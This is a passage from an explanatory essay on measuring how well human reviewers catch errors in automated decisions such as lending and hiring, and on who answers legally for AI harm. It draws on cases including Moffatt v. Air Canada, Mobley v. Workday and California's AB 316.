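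It falls further as the AI improves. If the lender buys a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the careful team will correct 80 of its 200 errors and add 98 new ones, a net increase of 18 errors, even though the reviewers work just as well as before.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the lender's computers already record every change. But a high rate doesn't prove good oversight, since the worse team in the example has the higher rate. A reviewer who found all 500 errors and changed nothing else would override 5% of decisions. A reviewer who overturned every twentieth decision without reading the application would have the same rate, but would leave the lender with 950 errors.

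The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. It is right not to draw a stronger conclusion, because if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers could have caught every error or almost none.

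A very low override rate is more informative. Reviewers who never override the AI catch none of its errors. If they override 1% of decisions and the AI gets 5% wrong, they catch at most a fifth of its errors.

The lender would learn more by checking what share of the overrides were right. When there are only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The careful team was right in 200 of its 295 overrides (68%), and the hasty team in 200 of its 675 (30%). The lender can estimate this share from a month's overrides without knowing how many errors the reviewers missed.

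A high rate of correct overrides may point to a problem with the system itself. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design, and an organisation shouldn't use it until it has dealt with those risks.

### Sensitivity and caution

The lender might hope to fix the hasty team by telling it to override less. It could use signal detection theory to work out whether that would help. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to oversight, where the signal is an error by the AI.

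In the standard version of the theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression, weak or strong, that the AI may be wrong. Wrong decisions tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but some right decisions give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. She overturns a decision when the impression passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and her response bias is how readily she reports an error, which depends on where she sets the threshold. A higher threshold reduces *f*, but it also reduces *s*.

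The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The careful team has a *d′* of about 2.1 and the hasty team about 1.4, so the hasty team is both worse at recognising errors and quicker to overturn decisions. If the hasty team became strict enough to overturn only 1% of right decisions, it would in theory catch about 17% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. The lender would end up with about 508 errors, well below the current 775 but no better than having no reviewers. Even the best possible threshold would only reduce the total to about 485.

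Telling the hasty team to be more careful can therefore limit the damage, but the team also needs help recognising errors, such as better information or more time. Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and bias.

They also apply the theory to unfair decisions, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors. One reviewer may think it unfair that a lender's AI refuses women more often than men. Another may object only if it refuses women who would have repaid. If the lender doesn't tell them which standard to use, it can't compare how many unfair decisions each reviewer catches.

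### What the time costs

At six minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 applications takes 1,000 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month, the lender needs nine of them. The careful team would prevent a net 105 errors, or one for every nine and a half hours of work. The reviews may be worth that time if an error would deny someone a home loan, but perhaps not if it would only leave them with a slightly lower credit limit.

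At thirty seconds a case, the work takes 83 hours, and one person could do it with time to spare. But the lender can't assume that *s* would still be 40% at that speed. It could find out by giving randomly chosen reviewers different amounts of time for similar cases. The same arithmetic can be used to check a company's claims quickly. A lender with one reviewer for 10,000 cases a month gives her 43 seconds for each, regardless of its written policy.

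It may be better to spend the time on fewer cases. Suppose the AI can identify the 1,000 decisions it is least sure about, and these include 300 of its 500 errors. Reviewing each for six minutes takes 100 hours. Even the hasty team, if it performed as before, would correct 120 errors and add only 35, leaving 415 in total. The team now does some good because 30% of the decisions it reviews are wrong, which raises the break-even *f* to about 17%.

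This works only if the AI's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors. It also leaves 9,000 decisions without a reviewer, and those could break the rules on automated decisions even if they are accurate.

### Planted cases

To estimate *s*, the lender can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which EDPS recommends as a model. It inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed them. The lender should use invented applicants, or stop the planted decisions before they take effect, so that no real person is refused a loan because of a test.

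If the reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the estimate of *s* is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. The lender would need to plant about 400 errors to halve the width of that interval.

Estimating *f* by planting right decisions is harder because *f* is so small. If the reviewers overturn one of 100 planted decisions, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to more than 5%, a range that includes both teams' rates. The lender would need to plant about 1,000 right decisions to be reasonably sure that the careful team's rate is below the break-even point.

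A lender that already knows *e* can estimate *f* with less work. The override rate is *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so *f* is the override rate minus *es*, divided by 1 − *e*. Suppose *s* is between 30% and 50%. The hasty team's 675 overrides then include 150 to 250 corrections, so most are mistakes even at the top of the range. The careful team's 295 overrides include the same number of corrections, so just over half of them are right even at the bottom. A hundred planted errors are therefore enough to show that the hasty team does harm, but barely enough to show that the careful team helps.

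All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Staff who invent them will tend to choose errors they can easily imagine, such as an income with an extra zero. Real errors from past cases would be better, but the test can include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

### A second review of real cases

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same application from the original file, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This method doesn't require invented errors. The EDPS recommends this kind of independent parallel assessment for important decisions because the first judgement can't bias the second. A lender can also use it on a sample of applications to measure how well its ordinary review works.

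Suppose the lender does this for all 295 of the careful team's overrides and for a random 500 of the 9,705 cases in which the team agreed with the AI. It would find that about 200 overrides were right. It would also find about 15 errors in the sample of 500, which suggests that the team missed about 290 in the whole month. The AI therefore made about 490 errors, and the team caught 41% of them. Because 15 is a small number, the true *s* could be from about 30% to 55%. At six minutes a case, the exercise takes about 80 hours, and it gives the lender an estimate of all three numbers.

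But the second reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to 2% of the correct decisions in the sample, they will report about 25 errors instead of 15, and the first team will look much worse than it is. A third person, preferably one with more time than either reviewer had, should settle the disagreements.

Mistakes that both reviewers make are harder to deal with. If a clerk typed the wrong income into the file, both will rely on it. They will also share any prejudice that is common in the office. Because the reviewers agree, the lender will count their shared mistake as a success.

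### Appeals and repayments

Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers could not see, such as an income that a clerk mistyped, because applicants know what they earn. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) advises organisations to count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. But these counts can miss errors, because most people with a good case may never appeal, and nobody appeals against a loan they should not have been given.

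If borrowers whom the reviewers approved against the AI's advice default much more often than other borrowers, the reviewers were probably wrong to overturn those refusals. A difference in defaults takes a year or more to appear, and repayment is weak evidence about any single decision, because a borrower who was a good risk in March may lose her job in June.

The lender can't check refusals in the same way, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose a reviewer distrusts self-employed people and refuses many whom the AI had approved. Those applicants never receive loans, so the repayment data can't reveal her mistakes. The data does show the defaults when a colleague approves too many people, so a lender that judged its reviewers by defaults alone would encourage them to refuse more applicants.

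The lender could learn more by giving loans to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Doing so would cost it money and could hurt borrowers who can't repay, so it suits small loans better than mortgages.

### When some errors are worse than others

The formula so far counts every error equally. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Taking severity into account can reverse the result. The hasty team adds 475 errors and corrects 200, but it still reduces total harm if the errors it corrects are, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as those it adds.

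That is unlikely for loans, where the two kinds of error are similar, but quite plausible for cancer screening, where a reviewer may catch a missed tumour but cause two or three unnecessary scans. EDPS suggests telling reviewers which type of error to look out for, and contrasts a missed breast cancer with a bank's false alarm about fraud. In signal detection theory, this amounts to telling reviewers where to set their threshold.

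Before it measures anything, a business should decide how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed tumour. If it decides afterwards, it can choose the number that makes its reviewers look useful. It should also count the harm to patients or applicants, not only its own losses, because wrongly refusing a loan may cost a lender almost nothing.

### When the errors fall on one group

An average can also hide who benefits from the review. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed. The AI makes 230 errors on their applications and 270 on the other 9,000, the same total of 500 as before. The careful team understands payslips but not business accounts, so it corrects only 20 of the 230 errors for self-employed applicants and 180 of the 270 for everyone else. It overturns 1% of correct decisions in each group.

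Overall, *s* is still 40%, *f* is still 1%, and errors still fall from 500 to 395. But the error rate for employees falls from 3% to about 2%, while for the self-employed it falls only from 23% to about 22%. The self-employed were nearly eight times as likely as employees to suffer an error before the review, and are eleven times as likely after it.

If the lender planted 100 errors at random, only about ten would involve a self-employed applicant, too few to reveal this. It has to plant enough errors in each group that matters, and include enough cases from each group in its samples for second review. The EDPS similarly recommends samples diverse enough to reveal different effects on different groups.

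The groups may also be based on the AI's scores. In recruitment, the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. If nobody opens those applications, *s* is zero for low-scoring candidates, however carefully the managers read applications from high-scoring ones. An employer should therefore plant some excellent applications with low scores.

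### When reviewers know about the test

Reviewers who suspect a test may reject more recommendations. Suppose the careful team hears that this week's files contain planted errors. It catches 60% of them instead of 40%, but it also overturns 4% of right decisions instead of 1%. A manager who looks only at the planted errors will see a large improvement, but at these rates the lender would end up with 580 errors a month instead of 395.

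The override rate is useful here because it would have jumped from 2.95% to 6.8%. If reviewers override much more often during a test than in an ordinary month, the test hasn't measured their ordinary work. Spreading a few planted cases over the whole year is better, because reviewers then know the cases exist but not when to expect them. Immediate feedback, as in airports, helps reviewers learn, but it may also teach them to recognise planted cases. A lender that wants to measure *s* might do better to give feedback at the end of the month.

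Being watched can also make reviewers override an algorithm less. In Poland, public employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much help each unemployed person would get. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

One of the most common recommendations is to log each override and the reasons for it. The ICO expects organisations to do this in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. But if a reviewer has to write a paragraph when she disagrees and nothing when she agrees, she has a reason to agree, especially at the end of the day. The lender could ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements too. On the same page, the ICO also calls for a log of human review decisions and the considerations behind them, which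 a business could sensibly read as covering agreements.

### What regulators ask businesses to measure

The EDPS checklist comes closest to the tests described here. Organisations use it to check whether they have performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the override frequency. It also covers planting anomalies to record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, and regularly sampling past decisions, with a suggested sample of 10%. An organisation can calculate *f* from these indicators if it also estimates how often the AI is wrong. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

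The British and Dutch regulators also describe planted cases, which they call "mystery shopping". The ICO lists these only as an option, but it does expect a documented plan for testing the AI's outputs, with a sample size, target accuracy rates and tolerances. That testing would give a business its estimate of *e*. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls the number of rejected outputs a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests that reviewers should sometimes decide a case entirely without the algorithm, which is a useful check on whether they still have the skill to disagree with it.

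None of these documents sets a minimum for *s* or a maximum for *f*. A single figure for every business would make little sense, because the break-even point depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. A regulator could still require each business to estimate the three numbers, publish them and explain why it thinks its review does more good than harm. This requirement would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than a rule requiring training or a stop button.

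The main objection to testing reviewers is the expertise and staff time it takes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that small firms may not have the expertise to run proper experiments, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It suggests starting with a checklist and testing reviewers directly where the checklist gives no clear answer. This is sensible for a shop that uses AI twice a week, but less convincing for the lender, which already spends 1,000 hours a month on review and could run the second review in 80.

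The lender has to do this again whenever it replaces its model, because the new model will make different errors, which the reviewers may not recognise. The EDPS tells organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

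## Who answers for harm to the public

Even with its careful team, the lender makes 395 wrong decisions a month, and one of these may stop a woman from buying the flat she wanted. Under UNESCO's recommendation, AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. She would want to know who is responsible for the decision and what that person owes her.

### Task, accountability and liability

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. A person is responsible for a task if it is her job to do it. She is accountable for it if others can require her to explain how she did it and can judge her answer. She is liable for harm if the law makes her bear the consequences, usually by paying compensation.

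The loan reviewer must check the application and may have to explain to her manager how she did it. But the lender chose the model, set her workload and knows how many errors get through, so the lender must account to the applicant and the regulator. The lender will normally be liable too. The applicant has no contract with the reviewer, who probably couldn't afford to compensate the applicant. A job description that makes the reviewer "responsible for AI decisions" gives her the task of checking them, but the lender is still accountable and normally liable.

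American discrimination law separates doing a task from being liable for it. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main employment discrimination statutes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts the appeals court's reasoning that Congress had exempted small employers to protect people with limited resources, so it can't have meant to expose individual employees to liability. The appeals court also considered personal liability unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for its supervisors' discrimination will soon stop them.

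A business can also be accountable without being liable. An Indonesian business that ignores the 2023 circular may have to explain itself to the ministry, but the circular gives nobody a right to compensation. The manufacturer of a defective product, by contrast, may have to pay even if it was not careless.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about that behaviour and have enough control over it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on its instructions, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it, and neither meets this condition. Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up such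 machines, so he expected it to face this gap in responsibility.

A lending model might learn from old loans to mark down applicants who move house often, and so refuse a nurse who has moved four times for hospital training posts. No engineer wrote that rule, no manager approved it, and the reviewer saw only the score.

One reply is that the lender knew enough to be responsible. It couldn't predict that the model would refuse this nurse, but it knew that the model gets about 5% of decisions wrong and used it anyway. Similarly, a brewery that sells a million bottles can expect some to burst without knowing which. *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) also argues that harm isn't morally accidental just because it came about through statistical inference. This answers Matthias for errors of a known kind, probably most errors, but not for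 harm that nobody could have foreseen after proper testing.

For those harms, the law can still decide who pays. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong. A legislature can treat AI the same way and make the business that profits from it pay. But a statute can't make someone blameworthy. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that people harmed by a robot will look for someone who deserves punishment and may find no one. That may be hard on the victims, but it seems better than punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

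Much of the gap may come from how a business divides its work. Pazdera describes managers who rely on the model's output, technical teams who treat every ethical question as a technical one, and directors who know too little to supervise either. Each of them could truthfully say that the nurse's refusal was somebody else's concern. The lender can prevent this by making one senior manager accountable for the whole system, including the parts others built.

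In *Krisis Akuntabilitas dalam Era Kecerdasan Buatan*, Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan use "phantom responsibility" for cases in which a human formally makes the decision but AI makes it in practice. They explain that Indonesia's electronic information law treats AI as an "electronic agent" and leaves responsibility with the operator of the electronic system. This sensible rule gives a refused applicant someone to pursue.

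The article nonetheless proposes a limited legal personality for AI, combined with human oversight. This would be a doubtful improvement, because an AI system has no money of its own and could pay damages only if somebody else had funded or insured it. A legislature could require the operator to carry that insurance without making the software a legal person.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

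One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and this crew suddenly had to do so without reliable speed readings.

The warehouse manager with ninety seconds for each dismissal could easily end up in this position. If a newspaper reports that the company dismissed a packer because of a broken scanner, the company blames human error and dismisses the manager too. A rule that requires a human decision can make this worse, because it guarantees the company an employee to blame.

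Operators are sometimes at fault. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put one employee behind the wheel to watch the road, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to her inattention, but it also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

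The safety driver had some control, since she could have watched the road. Uber also knew, or should have known, that a person who watches a car drive itself for hours will stop paying attention. Both deserved blame, and her share doesn't reduce the company's, but prosecutors charged only her.

Civil law gives operators more protection, because injured people usually sue the company and the rule in *Miller* shields supervisors from some claims. But a reviewer can still lose her job, and a doctor her licence. Reviewers should still be accountable to some degree, because the experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that people check more carefully when they must answer for their accuracy. Before holding a reviewer responsible, a fair employer would find out whether she had the time, information and authority to catch the error. If she didn't, the person who set her workload should answer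 for the error.

### The airline and its chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline then refused him the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. He also rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

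The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed users of its chatbot a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in total.

No employee had told Moffatt anything false, so there was no reviewer to blame. The airline had left the job of answering him to software and was still liable. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier cases had dealt with companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance.

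The Moffatt decision has limited weight because it is a small claims ruling and doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on a finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known errors might have a defence, so a passenger given equally wrong advice could lose.

### A software supplier as the employer's agent

In Moffatt's case, one company ran the chatbot and owed the money. It is harder to settle who is responsible when an employer buys its hiring software from another company, as the lender bought its credit scores in the SCHUFA case. The court in *Mobley v. Workday* may decide how far American law holds the supplier liable.

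Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one of these jobs at 12:55 a.m. and received his rejection 55 minutes later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that the discrimination statutes apply to employers and that it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Her reasoning had three steps:

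1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company can be an agent in this sense if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it, and rejecting applicants is such a function.
3. The statutes don't distinguish between a person who performs that function and software that does.

The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, but the spreadsheet would play no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some candidates and reject others. She dismissed the theory that Workday is an employment agency because Mobley hadn't alleged that it finds candidates for employers.

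The judge also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the tool don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know in order to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if suppliers weren't liable either, nobody would be. This responsibility gap would arise even with a predictable tool, since the supplier in the example knows exactly what its tool does. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that liability for agents exists to close this gap.

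The judge noted in the ruling that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law the supplier is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

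As in the Cigna case, these rulings don't establish that the allegations are true, or even that Workday was an agent. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024. The remaining claims are mainly about disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the jobs one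 by one. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday defends itself by pointing to human decisions. Its statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* describes its tools as designed with human oversight "at their core". This is a good defence if recruiters really read the applications. But if they read only the top forty, Workday is pointing to people who never saw the others, and a rejected applicant needs the employer's records to prove it.

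Those records have been hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from those customers. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, cites experts who think such lawsuits are rare partly because applicants don't know that employers use AI.

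### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected in Moffatt's case. Its legislature passed AB 316 in 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. If someone sues a business that developed, modified or used AI, the business may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law covers both developers and deployers, so neither can blame the software as a defense. They can still blame each other, because the law allows evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or company, as well as evidence about causation and foreseeability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude such evidence, and the final text meets that objection.

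The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case under the law. It found no example of a defendant who had successfully used the defence that AB 316 forbids. The ban is still worthwhile because it saves injured people from having to fight that argument repeatedly in court. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

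A Californian lender can't plead that the model acted by itself, but it can still use a version of Matthias's argument by pleading that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Much will depend on how precisely a court expects a business to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that the model would refuse this particular nurse for moving house, but it was easy to foresee that a model trained on old loans would penalise some people for harmless facts about their lives. It seems fairer to ask whether the business could have foreseen that general kind of harm, because otherwise it could improve its defence by learning less about its own system.

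### Defective software in the EU

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

Proving a defect and its causal link to the harm can be difficult with a system that few people understand. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The directive also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that still controlled the product after the sale, for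 example through updates, can't automatically escape liability because the defect appeared later.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence leaves open part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves. It would help a patient whose insulin pump gives her the wrong dose because of faulty AI, but not the woman who lost the flat. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

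The woman could instead claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers damage caused by a breach of the regulation. She would have to prove both the breach and the damage. An automated refusal without a valid exception would be a breach. If a reviewer properly considered her application but made an honest mistake, there may be no breach, and she may get nothing for the same loss.

### What protection requires besides a reviewer

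Most people never claim compensation for harm. The duty to protect the public, which the Indonesian circular links especially to the use of data, requires a business to do a good deal before any harm occurs.

A business should start with an impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm, how badly, and what would prevent it. The GDPR already requires one when a business systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases serious decisions on the results. Unlike Article 22, this rule isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The assessment is most useful if it is done before the lender signs a contract for the model, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to find the risks acceptable.

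The business should then test the system for discrimination before using it and regularly afterwards. New York City requires an independent bias audit every year for certain hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary. Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, although a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

Testing protects applicants only if someone acts on the results, and outsiders may never learn them. In the Workday case, the magistrate judge held that the company could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to arrange their testing the same way. That is sensible advice for a defendant, and companies might test less if every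 result could end up in court. But a company that advertises its testing while withholding the results is asking the public to believe it is fair without seeing the evidence. Requiring companies to give a regulator the main figures would be a reasonable compromise.

Data protection matters even when every decision is right. The lender should collect only the payslips and bank statements the model needs, restrict who can open them and delete them on time. If they leak, the GDPR normally gives the lender 72 hours to notify the regulator, and the lender must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Indonesia's data protection law sets a similar three-day limit but requires notice to both the authority and the people affected.

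When a business tells people that it uses AI, they can protect themselves. For example, an applicant who knows that a model will read her form can check that she entered her income correctly.

Incident reporting protects people beyond the business's own customers. If a lender discovers that its model misreads the payslips of part-time workers, every other lender using the same model needs to know. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Developers often depend on deployers to notice problems, so the lender should tell its supplier even if its own reviewers caught every case.

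When harm occurs, the business should offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Moffatt had to go to a tribunal for a few hundred dollars, and he won more than a year after his flight. Many people would have given up. Pazdera treats this kind of redress as part of preventing harm, along with testing before use, monitoring and responding quickly when something goes wrong.

Finally, the business can decide not to use the system. Matthias thought this unrealistic for society as a whole, but it is realistic for one warehouse. The company could drop the productivity score and have supervisors talk to workers who fall behind, as they did before the software existed. Pazdera argues that a business should show that AI benefits the people it affects, and that lower costs for the business are not enough. This test is demanding, since many useful systems mainly save money, but it seems right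 at least when a system's errors harm people who didn't choose it and gain nothing from it.

### A careful recruiter and a hidden advert

A recruitment agency is filling a warehouse supervisor vacancy without using AI to score applicants. A recruiter spends half an hour on each of the 200 applications, phones people when something is unclear and decides for herself whom to interview. She meets every condition for meaningful human involvement.

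The agency uses AI to place its adverts. The system has learned that men click on warehouse jobs more often, so it shows the advert to 18,000 men and 2,000 women. One in a hundred of each group applies, so the recruiter gets applications from 180 men and 20 women. She treats all 200 fairly and invites a tenth of each group, 18 men and two women.

The agency has complied with the human-decision rule but failed to protect the public. Perhaps the AI made a decision each time it withheld the advert, but each woman missed only one advert, and few laws would treat that as a serious decision about her. Training the recruiter better wouldn't help, because the women who never saw the advert aren't in her files. They can't appeal either. The agency could have found the problem in an afternoon by counting who saw the advert, then changed the system's settings or paid for an ordinary listing.

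### Twelve thousand rebookings

An airline can protect people well without reviewing each case. If a storm cancelled its flights and stranded 12,000 passengers, fifty employees spending three minutes on each passenger would need twelve hours to rebook them all. By then, other travellers would have bought many of the remaining seats. The airline's AI could rebook everyone in ten minutes, without anyone approving the new flights.

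Before using the system, the airline tested it on the records of earlier storms, found that it gave wheelchair users later flights than other passengers, and corrected the problem. Its engineers also made it impossible for the system to separate a young child from a parent. The airline tells each passenger that software chose her flight and lets her switch to another free of charge for two days. Supervisors watch the totals and can stop the system. If the system's mistake strands someone overnight, the airline pays for the hotel without dispute.

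These measures protect passengers better than an exhausted employee would with three minutes for each passenger. A passenger knows better than any reviewer whether she can travel on Thursday, and she can change the decision herself.

Missing a funeral could count as a serious effect under the GDPR. The airline would then need an exception from Article 22, probably contractual necessity, and would have to offer human intervention. Whether or not the law requires this, the airline should keep a staffed desk. If a passenger can't find a flight on her screen that gets her to a funeral in time, an authorized employee can buy her a seat on another airline.

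## Arguments for and against requiring a human

The airline's software rebooked passengers better than its exhausted employees could have, but it made sense to keep a staffed desk. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the law should require a person in such cases. Their arguments are easiest to compare when the machine is clearly better at the job.

Imagine an insurer that pays a monthly income to customers who become too ill to work. It tests a new system on 10,000 claims where later medical evidence showed who was really too ill. The best panel of doctors it can find gets 800 of them wrong, and the system gets 400 wrong. Even after studying the file and talking to the claimant, no reviewer objects to the system's wrong decisions more often than to its right ones. The insurer starts using the system, which wrongly refuses a claim from a bus driver whose exhaustion comes and goes.

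### People catch errors that machines make

The argument from accuracy runs as follows.

1. AI systems make errors that seriously harm people.
2. A person who reviews a system's decisions corrects more errors than she adds.
3. A business should take reasonable steps to reduce serious errors.
4. Therefore, a business should have a person review serious decisions.

Critics answer the first premise by pointing out that people err too, often for worse reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a finding that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. But the argument for requiring a human doesn't depend on people erring less than machines. A person can still notice mistakes a machine missed, just as a proofreader can improve the work of a better writer.

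The second premise did hold in Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

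MIDAS was wrong so often that a reviewer who overturned its accusations at random would have reversed far more false ones than true ones. But if reviewers overturn 5% of the insurer's system's 10,000 decisions without being able to tell which are wrong, they correct 20 errors and add 480. That raises the total from 400 errors to 860, more than the panel makes without any software.

In defense of the second premise, real reviewers sometimes do better, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did when their scores were faulty. The premise is therefore true of only some systems. The third premise is also limited, because a business could spend the reviewers' wages on improving the software instead, and the word "reasonable" lets it choose whichever option prevents more harm. For the insurer's medical decisions, the argument from accuracy counts against having a human decide.

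### Only a person can give reasons and answer for them

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on who makes fewer errors.

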